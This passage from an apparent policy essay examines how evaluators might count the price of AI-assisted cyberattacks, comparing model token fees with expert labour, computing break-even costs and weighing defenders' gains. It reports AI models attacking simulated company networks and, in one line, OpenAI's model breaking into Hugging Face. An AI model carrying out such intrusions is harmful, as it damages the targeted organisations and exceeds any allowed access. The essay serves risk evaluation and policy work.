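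Pilz and colleagues add that biotechnology may strongly favour attackers, so defenders might be unable to prevent the harm even with better AI. They advise governments to respond early to dangerous AI abilities and prepare ways of restricting their spread. Governments that waited for the price to fall before acting would lose most of the time they have to prepare.

### Objections to counting price

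A model's fee may be too small a part of an attack's cost to deserve much attention. Results from AISI's simulated company network support this view. A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack on that network, or $2,000 of work at $100 an hour. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though neither model finished the attack on average. An attacker who would otherwise hire the expert would get almost all of the saving from having a model that can do the work, and little more from choosing the cheaper model.

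Token fees can still determine whether a large campaign is worth running. At the rate AISI gives for Opus 4.5, the tokens in the ARTEX certificate campaign would have cost about $30,600, instead of at most $1,500. A better model might have needed fewer tokens or found more certificates, so the real saving was probably smaller. Even so, few people would risk $30,600 on a campaign with such a low success rate.

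Evaluators can't see what criminals spend on servers, stolen accounts or avoiding arrest, but they can publish the level of such costs at which their conclusion would change. For models A and B, this is $600 per attempt. If an attacker buys access to a company's network for $439, the recent average, and has no other costs, B is still cheaper, at $4,890 per success compared with about $6,100 for A. Another $161 of risk or labour per attempt would make them equally expensive per success. Police and fraud investigators may not know the exact cost, but they can often judge whether it is above or below such a figure.

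Tests can also account for some of the consequences of failure. The simulated networks in AISI's July study had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so a clumsy model could fail repeatedly and keep going. Ending the run at the first serious alert would count those failures against it. Rodriguez and colleagues also suggest measuring how easily the model can repeat a task on many targets, which would capture labour savings that a fee doesn't reflect.

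Defenders also benefit from cheaper and better AI, so considering only attackers' savings could exaggerate the danger. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) reports that well-known organisations disclosed about 1,300 serious software flaws in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the previous monthly record. The jump followed Project Glasswing, Anthropic's effort to use its Mythos model for defence. But finding a flaw protects people only after they install the fix, and attacks on zero-day flaws multiplied once the flaws became public. Cheap models could help criminals exploit newly disclosed flaws before slower organisations update their software.

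The same disagreement arises over open-weight models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's model broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system able to stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, who opposes releasing dangerous abilities openly, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can.

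Both may be right about different victims. A technology company with its own security engineers can adopt a new model quickly, whereas a hospital may depend on old equipment that is hard to update. Evaluators could account for this by testing attacks against a well-maintained network and a poorly maintained one. If defenders use AI well, a model's success rate should fall on the well-maintained network even as attempts get cheaper. On the poorly maintained network, the attacker gets the full benefit of the lower price.
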